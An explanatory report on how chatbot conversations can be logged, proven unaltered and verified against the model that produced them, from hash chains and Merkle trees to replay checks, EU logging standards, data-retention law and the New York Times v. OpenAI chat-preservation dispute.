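The customer is right. The chatbot recommended a mortgage that required an income of $90,000 to someone with an income of $58,000, although the software had supplied the correct rule. The approval did not allow any recommendations. The prompt changed two days before the conversation, and the trail contains no approval or waiver for version 15. The bank can now compensate the customer and list everyone else who talked to the chatbot after 10 March.

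The record does not prove that the new prompt caused the bad advice. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a trail establishes the order of events but not their causes. The bank can investigate by running the logged input a few hundred times with each prompt. If version 15 leads to a recommendation in 40% of runs and version 14 in 1%, the engineer's change very probably caused the bad advice. If the two rates are about equal, the fault was already there when the committee approved the system, and the bank should look at how the committee tested it.

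### Conversations that branch

Most chat apps let people go back to an earlier point in a conversation, so the messages may not form a single sequence like the one in the record above, where turn 6 follows turn 5. Suppose the customer asks which mortgage to choose and gets the recommendation. The customer then asks for a new reply and gets a referral to a loan officer, then edits the question to mention a second income and gets a third answer. The app now displays only one of the three replies. If the bank saves each conversation only as it last appeared on the screen, it loses the other two, and the customer may have acted on one of them.

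The system should never overwrite a message. It should give each message its own identifier and record the identifier of the message before it, so that the log forms a tree in which replies to the same question are alternatives. The log also needs an entry each time the customer switches branches, because otherwise it won't show which reply was on the screen at a given moment.

A full tree also protects the deployer. If a chatbot promises an undeserved refund in 3% of its replies to a given question, a customer who asks for 20 versions has a 46% chance of seeing the promise at least once. The customer's screenshot would be genuine, but only the tree would show the other 19 answers. A tribunal might well treat that customer differently from one who asked once and believed the reply, though a regulator would still want to know about the 3% error rate.

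Deletion can mean that a conversation disappears from the customer's view, from the deployer's log, or from both. Whatever the deployer's policy, the log should record the deletion itself, with the time, the identifiers and who requested it. Without that record, an auditor who finds a gap cannot tell whether the customer deleted the conversation or the capture software failed. Some products will also have saved notes from the conversation before it was deleted and may keep using them in later replies.

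If a customer types on both a phone and a laptop during a conversation, two messages may follow the same reply, which again makes a branch. The server should assign the time and order of messages, because phone clocks can be wrong. A customer who closes the app halfway through a reply has seen only part of it, even though the server holds the whole text and the laptop will display it later. The log should therefore record when the system generated, sent and displayed each reply as separate events. If an anonymous visitor logs in partway through a chat, the log should also link the identifiers from before and after the login.

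### What it costs to store

All this text takes up little storage. Twelve kilobytes, or roughly 2,000 English words, is a generous average for a conversation with a customer-service chatbot. At that size, 100,000 conversations a day add up to 1.2 gigabytes, or about 440 gigabytes a year. If storage costs two cents per gigabyte a month, storing a full year's conversations costs about $9 a month.

Saving the full input and reply at every exchange takes much more storage, because the software sends the model the whole conversation so far each time. For six exchanges of 2 kilobytes each, such a log stores 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 42 kilobytes instead of 12. Saving a 20-kilobyte system prompt with each exchange adds another 120. Storing each prompt version once and referring to it by number avoids most of the extra storage, but even without that, the log would take up only 5.9 terabytes a year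 and cost about $120 a month at the same price.

Audio is the exception, because a ten-minute call at ordinary telephone quality takes 4.8 megabytes, 400 times as much as the text conversation. A deployer that recorded 100,000 such calls a day would collect 175 terabytes in a year, and storing them would cost about $3,500 a month by the end of that year. A large company could afford that, but it would be a noticeable expense.

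The greater expense is making the records usable and safe. At six replies per conversation, there would be 219 million entries a year, and Ojewale and colleagues point out that volumes like this require software that can summarise, search and flag entries. Privacy is a better reason than cost to record less.

### The two draft standards

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events but does not specify which fields to record. Two technical standards are meant to supply that detail: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems in general, and prEN 18229-1, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) describes this division as deliberate, with the international standard containing the technical content and the European one connecting it to the Act. Once the EU cites a European standard in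 its Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the law it covers.

ISO/IEC's draft international standard *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a log entry as typically combining descriptive data, such as the time and source, with the content. Three kinds of activity trigger entries: ordinary operation, including users' requests and their outcomes; automated monitoring for attacks, bias or drift; and human oversight. The draft also defines the moment when a person takes over from the system, which would be useful for recording a chat that a loan officer joins halfway.

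It leaves each organisation to choose which events to log according to risk, and the technical documentation must justify the choice. The documentation must also cover the precision of timestamps, any limits set for privacy, and how the system handles failures, such as a full log. A chatbot's deployer therefore has to decide whether to take the chatbot offline when logging fails or let it continue unrecorded.

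Most of the information the draft requires in an entry is about malfunctions. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrotechnical association, lists error codes, severity, failed operations, retries and recovery steps, along with times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. BankGPT's bad advice would have produced no error code, because the software did not malfunction. A deployer would have a record of that reply only if it had decided beforehand to log replies to customers as events.

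The European draft has a similar gap. For the purposes of Article 12, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning, well enough to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is what an auditor needs to check, but a log could meet the definition without containing what any one customer read. The draft is stricter about hazards. Providers must grade the harm that could result, and if it is irreversible, they must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

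Neither standard is finished. National bodies voted on the international draft between November 2025 and February 2026, and it had reached the final-draft stage by early June. The German standards institute's project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, lists it as a project, and its entry in a European repository, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, lists it as a final draft. Neither page is dated. The European draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to make the Act's standards available by the end of 2026, but the catalogue entries for the two logging standards now give planned publication dates of May and June 2027. That would leave companies about six months before the first high-risk duties begin in December 2027, and the wording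 may still change.

### How gaps come to light

Deployers usually discover that their records are inadequate when somebody asks for something the records do not contain, but sometimes there is an earlier sign. For example, if a deployer uses a provider's general model name and the provider moves that name to a new version, replies may get longer, filters may act more often, or complaints may rise. The deployer's audit trail will have no entry for the change because nobody at the deployer made it. Choosing a dated version prevents such unexpected changes. Deployers that want the newest model can record the version identifier returned with each reply, if the provider supplies one, and ask the chatbot the same test questions every day.

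There is no such warning when a system prompt is unversioned. Staff edit it in a web form that keeps only the latest text, and the chatbot continues to work normally. If an auditor later asks for the prompt that was in force on 12 March, the deployer can produce only the current one. If the chatbot's behaviour has changed since then, the deployer is no better able than Grok's users were to tell whether an edited prompt was the reason.

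Records split between provider and deployer are hard for an investigator to join. The provider knows which model ran and what it produced, while the deployer knows who the customer was and what appeared on the screen. Matching the two by time does not work at scale. At 100,000 conversations a day with six replies each, the system sends about seven replies a second. If the two companies' clocks can differ by up to five seconds in either direction, about 70 replies could match a given record. A request identifier that both companies log solves this, but the companies must agree on it in advance. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that each company also publish a signed reference to its own entry, with a few harmless details such as the model version and a hash. An auditor could then link the two records without seeing either company's confidential data.

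A customer's screenshot may differ from the log for an innocent reason, such as a disclaimer that the website added or a filter that cut a sentence after the software had logged the reply. Logging the text at the last step before display prevents most of these mismatches, but someone could still edit the log afterwards. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, whose writer develops a log-signing tool and so has an interest in the matter, warns that whoever controls the servers can change ordinary logs without anyone noticing. Recording more fields would not prevent this, because the same person could edit those too.

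## Proving that a record is complete and unaltered

The organisation under investigation usually holds the log. When BankGPT's customer complains, the bank's staff search the bank's own servers, and the case depends on one entry, which records that the engineer changed the system prompt on 10 March. Someone with access to the database could change that date to 14 March, two days after the conversation. The log would look as orderly as before, and the approved prompt would appear to have been in force when the customer used BankGPT.

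Courts already use records like these. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists three American cases. In *United States v. Rinderknecht*, an affidavit cited the defendant's questions to ChatGPT as evidence of intent. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, the plaintiffs submitted whole conversations as evidence that a chatbot had contributed to harm. Confidence in such records depends on seized devices, admissions, or the assumption that the company has not altered its logs. The alternatives are no better, because anyone can forge a screenshot or edit an exported text, and a sharing link displays whatever the server holds when somebody opens it.

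An inspector has to establish that nobody has changed or removed entries since the conversation. The inspector may also doubt that the entries were true to begin with, for example that the declared model and prompt produced the reply. Hashes and outside timestamps remove most doubts about later changes with very little effort. Checking the model is harder, and the method depends on who holds a copy of it.

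### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. SHA-256, a common hash function, gives 32 bytes whatever the length of the input. Changing one comma in the input changes the whole output, and nobody has found two inputs with the same output. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry covers both the entry's own content and the hash of the entry before it. If $r_i$ is the content of entry $i$, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining end to end, then

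$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

Suppose the change of 10 March is entry 500 in the bank's audit trail, and an employee alters its date. A checker who recomputes the hash of entry 500 gets a different value from the stored one. If the employee replaces the stored hash too, entry 501 fails the check, because the software computed entry 501's hash from the old hash of entry 500. To hide the edit, the employee would have to recompute the hash of every later entry. Deleting, inserting or reordering entries breaks the links in the same way. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proves that anyone who produced two different sequences of records with the same final hash would also have found two different inputs with the same hash.

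Chaining and checking records takes little computing time. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small open-source library that chains the steps of AI-assisted work. Recording an event took 22 to 39 microseconds on one processor core, and checking it took 12. At those speeds, chaining the 219 million entries that a busy chatbot produces in a year would take less than two and a half hours, and checking them would take about 45 minutes. The software also detected all 2,000 random alterations that Nakrani made to test chains. The method guarantees that result, so the test mainly confirms that the code works.

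However, Nakrani acknowledges that whoever controls the storage can change an entry and then recompute the whole chain, and none of the 2,000 alterations was of this kind. The bank's database administrator could rebuild a year's chain in an evening, and the rebuilt chain would pass every check.

### Lodging the latest hash with an outsider

The latest hash in a chain depends on every entry before it. If the bank gives this 32-byte hash to an outsider every hour, it can no longer rebuild the chain unnoticed, because the new chain won't contain the hashes that the outsider holds. The outsider learns nothing from the hashes about what customers wrote.

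*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a log for AI agents that periodically sends a fingerprint of its latest batch of records to a timestamping service. The service returns the fingerprint signed with the date and time, following the internet standard RFC 3161. Under the EU's eIDAS regulation on electronic trust services, timestamps from officially qualified services carry a legal presumption of integrity, so anyone who disputes one has to show what is wrong with it. The system was still being built and the paper reports no measurements, but the timestamping uses well-established technology.

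Racioppi admits that entries can be altered until the next timestamp. With 600,000 replies a day, an hourly timestamp leaves up to 25,000 replies exposed, and a timestamp every minute leaves about 400. How much this matters depends on when the motive to falsify arises. In the mortgage case it arose months later, when the customer complained, so even a daily timestamp would have been early enough. Timestamps offer much less protection against a company that plans from the start to keep false records.

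Such a company could also keep two versions of its chain, have both timestamped, and later produce whichever suits it, since a timestamping service signs whatever it receives. To prevent this, the outsider has to keep the hashes and accept only one sequence from each deployer. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for websites' security certificates, deals with a similar problem by letting outsiders compare the hashes that a log has signed. Deployers could share their hashes in the same way, even though the conversation logs must stay private. If 10,000 deployers each sent a regulator one hash an hour, the regulator would receive 7.7 megabytes a day.

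### Proving that one conversation belongs to the set

A court that needs one customer's conversation should not have to receive everyone else's. With a simple hash chain, the bank would have to supply at least one hash for every later conversation. For a conversation in the middle of a million, that is half a million hashes, or 16 megabytes. A Merkle tree needs far fewer hashes.

Take four conversations, A, B, C and D. The software hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes the two pairs together. The final value is the root, which the bank lodges with the outsider:

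$$\text{root} = H\big(H(h_A \,\|\, h_B)\,\|\,H(h_C \,\|\, h_D)\big)$$

To prove that conversation C is in the log, the bank gives the court C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The court hashes C, joins the result to the hash of D and hashes the pair, then joins that result to the combined hash of A and B and hashes again. If the final hash equals the lodged root, the log contained C, word for word, when the bank lodged the root.

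The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of conversations adds one level. Twenty levels cover $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, conversations, so a proof for that many takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes, which is less than the text of most exchanges with a chatbot.

A hash can reveal information about a short, predictable text. If D were a one-line question about opening hours, someone with its hash could hash likely questions until one matched. Mixing a long random number into each conversation before hashing prevents this. Kao also recommends audit records of a fixed size, because an entry's length can reveal, for example, that a patient's notes were long.

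### A transcript that both sides sign

In June 2026, Xing and colleagues introduced the Verifiable Conversation Transcript (VCT), designed for conversations that people branch, delete or continue on another device. Each question and its reply form one record, and the record's hash covers both texts, the model settings, any files, the time, and the hash of the previous record. A regenerated reply starts a new chain from the point where the conversation branched. The last hash of each branch goes into a Merkle tree, whose root covers the whole conversation. The roots of all the customer's conversations go into a second tree, whose root covers the account.

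The server and the customer's device both sign the account root after each change. Suppose the mortgage customer received a recommendation on one branch and a referral to a loan officer on another, and the bank later removes the branch with the recommendation. The removal changes the conversation's root and therefore the account root, which no longer matches the bank-signed root on the customer's phone. The phone needs to store only the latest root, the signatures and some keys, not the conversations. Requiring both signatures also protects the bank, since a customer can't invent a damaging reply that the bank never signed.

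When a customer deletes a conversation, the server replaces the conversation's root with a hash of the old root and the time of deletion. The server can then erase the text and still keep evidence that the conversation existed. The customer's phone and laptop exchange their latest roots over an encrypted channel to detect whether the server is showing them different histories. If the roots conflict and each carries both signatures, they are evidence against the company, unless one of the devices is out of date.

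Xing and colleagues timed a prototype on a laptop. In an account with 20 conversations and about 21 kilobytes of text per exchange, adding an exchange took about 9 milliseconds and merging changes from several devices took 58 milliseconds. The timings exclude the network, the disk and the load of many simultaneous customers. The hashes and signatures added about 21 kilobytes to 2.3 megabytes of text, or 0.9%. This percentage is low because the messages were long. The overhead is roughly 200 bytes per exchange, so it would be nearer 10% for the 2-kilobyte exchanges of a customer-service chat, which is still small.

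The customer's signature is the weaker of the two. The design does not cover stolen or lost keys, so a customer could disown a conversation by claiming that someone else had the key. In a web chat, the code that checks and signs on the customer's behalf normally comes from the company's own server, so a dishonest company could change it. Independent software would solve this, but few customers would install it for something like a mortgage inquiry.

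### Conversations that never reached the log

A chain cannot reveal a conversation that the software never recorded. Nakrani admits AuditWeave attests only to what someone recorded and assumes the recording was honest. If a bank's software fails to log chats from its mobile app, every hash will still be correct even though those chats are missing. VCT has a narrower gap. It records a question only after the server returns a reply, so a question the system fails to answer leaves no trace. That could matter a great deal if the user of a companion chatbot was in distress.

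Receipts make it riskier for a bank to omit a conversation from its log. With each reply, the bank's server can send the customer's device a signed statement containing the hash of the text shown, the time and the conversation's identifier. If the bank later produces a log without that conversation, the customer can use the signed statement as evidence against it. VCT's signed roots serve this purpose. Jake Moffatt's screenshot was enough only because Air Canada did not dispute it.

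Receipts also help people who never look at theirs. Suppose a company drops 500 conversations from its log, and each affected customer has a 1% chance of checking a receipt against the log. The chance that at least one notices is $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or 99.3%. If only one conversation is missing, the chance falls to 1%, but in a dispute over a single conversation, the person complaining usually has the receipt. Numbering the receipts consecutively would also expose gaps, but it would let any customer work out how many conversations the company has.

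A deployer can also log conversations at a point they all have to pass through. Racioppi puts a proxy, an intermediary program, between AI agents and the services they use, and the services accept connections only from the proxy. A bank could do the same between its chat pages and its model. The bank would still control the proxy, so an auditor needs an outside count to compare with the log. Deployers that pay a provider by the token already have one in the provider's bill. If the bill covers 30% more tokens than the log contains, the auditor can ask the deployer to explain the difference, which may come from internal testing.

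### Replaying a reply with the same random draws

Even a complete and unaltered log can contain a false entry. The bank's log names BankGPT 7 as the model, but if the model ran on the provider's servers, the bank has only the provider's word that BankGPT 7 was the model used. A provider can save money by running a smaller model or by storing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with less precision. Providers also make mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug that degraded the replies of Anthropic's models for weeks before the company found it. It also cites tests of companies that serve the open model Kimi K2, in which some companies matched the reference version's use of tools only 61–72% of the time.

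Running the logged input again is the obvious check, but random sampling and rounding both change the result. Karvonen and colleagues remove the randomness by reusing the original random numbers. A computer's random number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Many systems choose a token by adding a random number $g_i$, multiplied by the temperature $T$, to each token's score $z_i$ and taking the highest total:

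$$t = \arg\max_i \,(z_i + T g_i)$$

If the random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, each token has exactly the probability that the temperature formula gives it. Anyone who knows the seed can recompute every random number $g_i$. For example, if two tokens have scores of 2 and 1 at a temperature of 1, and their random numbers are 0.3 and 1.1, the totals are 2.3 and 2.1, so the model should write the first token. If the log contains the second, the checker records a gap of 0.2. Rounding causes occasional small gaps, while a different model or setting causes more and larger ones.

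The checker feeds the whole logged conversation through the model at once, which is often three to five times faster than generating it, and averages the gaps over many tokens. The researchers tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights, and more than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. In the best cases, 300 tokens, about one medium-length reply, were enough to distinguish a model with its weights cut to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly. Smaller changes usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The standard version of the test could not reliably tell a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 for the largest model when the honest runs came from different types of processor. Replay is therefore better for checking a provider's service over many replies than for settling a dispute about a single reply.

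Rerunning the model to check a logged output requires no extra computation from the provider while it serves customers, but the checker needs the weights, the exact sampling method and the seed. The deployer therefore has to log the seed with the other sampling settings. Outsiders can't get the weights of a closed model. They can check an open model without a seed by sending requests at temperature 0, but a dishonest provider could run the correct model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

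A successful replay also does not prove that the customer saw the reply. Whoever chooses the seeds can try several and log the most convenient result. If the bank's faulty prompt produces a recommendation in 40% of runs and the bank wants to hide one, each new attempt has a 60% chance of producing a harmless reply. That reply would pass the replay test because the model did write it. A receipt or a hash lodged at the time of the conversation prevents this substitution.

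### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

Other methods check the model's intermediate results, so they don't need the seed. As it processes each token, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, the last list has 4,096 numbers per token, and saving it for 32 tokens would take 262 kilobytes. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes only the 128 largest numbers from one token in every 32, since rounding affects large numbers least, and encodes them in a 258-byte fingerprint. To check a record, someone with the model's weights runs the logged text through the model and compares the results with the fingerprint.

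The main test compares the exponents of the 128 numbers in a fingerprint, which give each number's rough size, and the fingerprint fails if more than 38 differ. Honest runs on different processors and software never had more than 28 mismatches. Secretly altering the prompt produced at least 67, even when the addition was a short instruction to praise tacos, and using a different model produced at least 125. The test classified every case in these experiments correctly. Making the fingerprints took about 0.26 milliseconds per token. A 300-token reply needs about ten fingerprints, so a bank sending 600,000 such replies a day would store an extra 1.5 gigabytes daily.

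The differences the researchers tested were fairly large. They found only a small margin between 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic and expect minor prompt changes to be much harder to detect, so rewriting one sentence of a long system prompt might go unnoticed. Karvonen and colleagues' more sensitive fingerprint compresses the activations with a random projection. It detected 4-bit weights from as few as two tokens and needed 25–75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

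Karvonen and colleagues point out, however, that all such fingerprints have a serious flaw as evidence of what a chatbot wrote. The fingerprints show that the text and the activations fit together, but not that the model chose the words. A forger could write a harmless reply by hand, run it through the correct model and obtain perfect fingerprints. Replay with the seed would expose this forgery, because the model would almost never have picked those words with those random numbers.

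### Proofs that keep the model secret

A customer or regulator who wants to check a closed model has neither its weights nor its hidden prompt. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The provider first publishes an identifier that commits it to particular weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rules. The system saves intermediate results while the model writes a reply. Afterwards, a separate program selects random pieces of the computation and proves that each one matches the commitment, within the limits of normal rounding. Anyone with the identifier, the request and the reply can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

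The scheme would also help an auditor tell whether a chatbot's instructions had changed. A provider that changed its hidden prompt would have to publish a new identifier or fail the checks. With it, Grok's users could have learned in May 2025 that the company had changed something, though not what.

The proofs take a lot of computing. For a model with 0.6 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards, proving one reply took 570 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, about 103 times as long as writing it. The proof was 8 megabytes and took 11 seconds to check. Song suggests proving only about 1% of replies, which would roughly double a provider's computing costs. Saving the intermediate results also slowed a model with 4 billion weights by 1–13%. The system accepted an honest proof and rejected 13 kinds of cheating, including compressed weights, skipped layers and a changed system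 prompt.

By default, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or substitute just under half of the tokens, and still pass the checks. The checks would still catch a provider that switched entirely to a cheaper model. If half the work is wrong, each random check has an even chance of finding an error, and the chance that 105 checks all miss is $2^{-105}$. But one false sentence about a mortgage, added to an otherwise genuine reply, could get through. Reducing the tolerance to 10% would take 2,073 checks instead of 315, about 6.6 times as many.

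An honest provider can also be rejected if its processors round less precisely than it has declared. Song found that a default setting in PyTorch, a widely used software library, causes this while the model processes the prompt, but not while it writes the reply. With suitable settings, five models with up to 30 billion weights produced no false rejections in about 1.8 million blocks of computation. Song has not yet completed the proof that the newest and fastest version of the method reveals nothing about the model.

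### What a bank, a regulator and a court need

For most deployers, ordinary write-once storage and an outside timestamp are enough. Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file before a set date. American brokers already do something close to this, because Rule 17a-4 requires them to keep electronic records either in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or in a system that tracks every change and deletion. The timestamp matters because a company could otherwise copy an edited log onto a new write-once system. Together, the storage and timestamp prevent the most likely abuse, altering records after a complaint, and the customer doesn't have to do anything. Receipts are worth adding where people act on what a chatbot tells them, as they do with mortgages and airline fares.

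A bank that rents servers to run an open model should occasionally replay a few thousand tokens, which costs very little and would detect most serious errors by the provider. With a closed model, the bank has to rely on its contract and on the provider's own tests.

Regulators should hold the deployers' hashes themselves, because a company that keeps two sets of records can defeat a simple timestamp. They can then demand Merkle proofs for specific conversations. To check a closed model, a regulator could choose logged replies and have the provider replay them under supervision. The provider could also run the model on sealed hardware that attests to the code it runs, although Song objects that this moves the trust to the chip maker. Zero-knowledge proofs will be the best way to check closed models if they become affordable for large ones, but a proof now costs 100 times as much as the reply.

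A court usually needs one conversation and has little reason to care which model wrote it. Air Canada's liability, for example, did not depend on the model. A receipt, or a Merkle proof with a timestamp, is sufficient. VCT can also produce a signed excerpt. This shows that nobody has altered the selected exchanges, but it does not show what was left out, so a court should ask for the whole conversation.

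Replay is useful to a court when the parties dispute what caused an output, for example whether the engineer's new prompt led BankGPT to recommend the mortgage. It requires a saved copy of the model version that produced the output. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes, which costs about 30 cents a month to store at two cents a gigabyte. If the provider deletes the weights when it retires the model, nobody can replay any of its conversations.

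## Deciding how long to keep conversations and who may read them

A detailed, complete log that nobody can alter makes good evidence, but the same qualities mean it can do great damage if the wrong people read it. People ask chatbots for help with symptoms, debts, immigration problems and letters to their partners. They often give a chatbot a full account where they would type only a few words into a search engine, and that account can include facts about other people who never agreed to be mentioned.

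A company can lose control of these records through carelessness or theft. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek open on the internet without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats in plain text. Courts and prosecutors can also demand conversations, and a company may find new uses for them, such as training a model or choosing advertisements. Encryption helps against thieves, but a court can still order whoever holds the key to produce the conversations. Only deletion protects against all of these risks, but it also destroys the evidence.

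### Laws that require deletion and laws that forbid it

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need for their purpose, a principle called data minimisation. Under the related principle of storage limitation, they may keep the data in identifiable form only for as long as that purpose lasts. The GDPR sets no fixed period, so each organisation must choose one and be able to justify it. A bank can justify keeping a chat about a mortgage for as long as the customer could sue over the mortgage, but it would struggle to justify keeping every chat in case one proves useful. Stricter rules apply to data about health, religion or sexual life, and any organisation that lets the public type freely into a chat will receive such data even if it doesn't ask for it.

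People can also demand erasure under Article 17, though exceptions let an organisation keep data that it needs for legal claims or that EU or national law requires it to keep. Under the less well-known Article 18, a person who needs data for a legal claim can require an organisation to keep it when the organisation would otherwise delete it. A European in Jake Moffatt's position who had taken no screenshot could have made that request if the airline still had the chat.

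In American litigation, the duty to keep evidence begins when a party can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Routine deletion before then is generally lawful unless a sector rule, such as the one for brokers, sets a minimum period. Once the duty begins, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge remedy the loss of electronic records that a party should have kept. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of them, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable.

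Deletion also seems to conflict with write-once storage and hash chains. A deployer can avoid most of the conflict by encrypting each conversation with a separate key and destroying that key when the conversation is due for deletion. Every copy of the conversation, including backups, then becomes unreadable, provided no copy of the key survives. The hash remains as evidence that the conversation existed.

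### The order to keep deleted chats

The largest dispute over chatbot records so far arose in a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news publishers and authors filed similar suits. The publishers say that OpenAI trained its models on their articles without permission and that ChatGPT reproduces them. In May 2024 they asked for chats related to their content. OpenAI replied that it could not readily search its stored chats because it compresses them for long-term storage and keeps only a few details, such as the date, searchable.

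In January 2025 the publishers complained that OpenAI was still deleting some chats. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had deleted. OpenAI did not commit to doing so. Wang's order of 13 May 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, then required the company from then on to preserve and segregate all output that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

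The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most business customers who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API). OpenAI said in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that it normally removes deleted chats within 30 days and that the order breached its commitments to users. In an objection filed on 3 June in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), the company called the order unprecedented and said no evidence justified it.

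The case for the order was a conjecture that people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might delete their chats afterwards, so the remaining chats would understate the copying. Wang did not intend to give the deleted chats to the publishers. She asked the parties to find a way to test whether those chats differed from the rest.

The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Daily News LP v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025) describes a test that OpenAI proposed for ending the preservation order. OpenAI would draw two random samples, each of five million exchanges, from one month of American consumer use. The first would be drawn from all exchanges, and the second would exclude those that users had deleted or conducted in Temporary Chat mode. OpenAI would search the prompts for the publishers' names, their web domains and the word "paywall", and would give the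 publishers only the number of matches. The order would end if the parties agreed that the numbers did not differ materially.

The idea was good because it could settle the question without anyone outside OpenAI reading a chat, but the design was weak because the first sample would also have consisted largely of ordinary retained chats. Suppose that 5% of exchanges were deleted or temporary, and that these matched the search twice as often as the others. If the second sample contained 300 matches, the first would contain about 315, a gap of 15, and chance alone often produces a gap of 25. A sample of only the deleted and temporary chats would have contained about 600 matches, a difference far too large to attribute to chance.

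On 26 June 2025 the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld Wang's order. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because the chats might infringe copyright.

The duty ended by agreement on 26 September, after four and a half months. The court's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October, still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The only new output it had to preserve was from accounts associated with about 90 web domains that the publishers had named, most of them apparently news sites. OpenAI says that it stores the older data securely and that only a small, audited legal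 and security team can access it.

The narrow hold is much easier to defend than the broad one because it covers specific accounts that might plausibly have been used to copy news articles. It would have been possible in May if the publishers had drawn up their list by then. The broad order also came too late to recover anything OpenAI had deleted in the 16 months after the Times sued, since it applied only to future deletions.

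### Twenty million conversations

A separate dispute concerned chats that users had not deleted. The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In August 2025 they chose the conversations from a list of dates and similar details. In October they asked for the whole sample, and OpenAI refused. OpenAI said it had agreed only to let them search the sample for relevant chats, and the publishers accused OpenAI of going back on its word.

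Wang ordered OpenAI in November to hand over all 20 million after removing identifying details, and she declined to reconsider on 3 December. She found the chats relevant to both sides, since those that reproduced articles would support the publishers and the rest would bear on OpenAI's defence that people mostly use ChatGPT for unrelated things. She considered the burden on users small because the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of chats OpenAI held, OpenAI was removing identifying details, and a protective order would limit who could read the chats.

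OpenAI (2025) disputed this reasoning in a memorandum of 10 December. Its strongest point was that removing identifying details takes out names, contact information and numbers but leaves the rest. A chat without a name may still describe an illness, a confidential trading strategy or a person's immigration status, and a reader may be able to work out whose it is. In 2006, after the internet company AOL published the searches of 650,000 unnamed users, two Times reporters identified one of them from her searches. OpenAI also pointed out that the Times had so far kept its own staff's chat logs out of the case by arguing that they contained sensitive material.

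OpenAI proposed to search the sample for passages that matched the publishers' articles, hand over the matching chats, and use automatic classifiers to measure how people used ChatGPT in the rest. The publishers estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations were relevant to their claims, or 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million. They objected that agreeing on searches would reveal their lawyers' strategy. OpenAI answered that both sides had already used such searches elsewhere in the case.

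On 5 January 2026 Stein upheld Wang's orders, finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI had relied on a ruling that protected people whose calls the government had wiretapped. Stein distinguished those people from ChatGPT's users, who had submitted their conversations voluntarily, as National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) explains. The users did act voluntarily in a narrow sense, but few can have expected a newspaper's lawyers to read their conversations.

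On privacy alone, OpenAI had the better proposal, but it would have required the publishers to trust their opponent's account of what it held and how well its searches worked. A search for matching passages can also miss a close paraphrase. Trusting OpenAI became harder to justify on 9 March 2026, when Wang ordered it to produce 88 million more chats, which *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes as "recently discovered". These chats dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

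The publishers asked the court on 9 July to sanction OpenAI. The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026) accuses the company of deleting or compressing billions of chats, replacing millions of the chats the publishers had chosen, and redacting the sample until it was "unusable". OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to Associated Press' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026), and OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that it complied with the order to produce the sample. The court had still not ruled on the copyright claims on 2 November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

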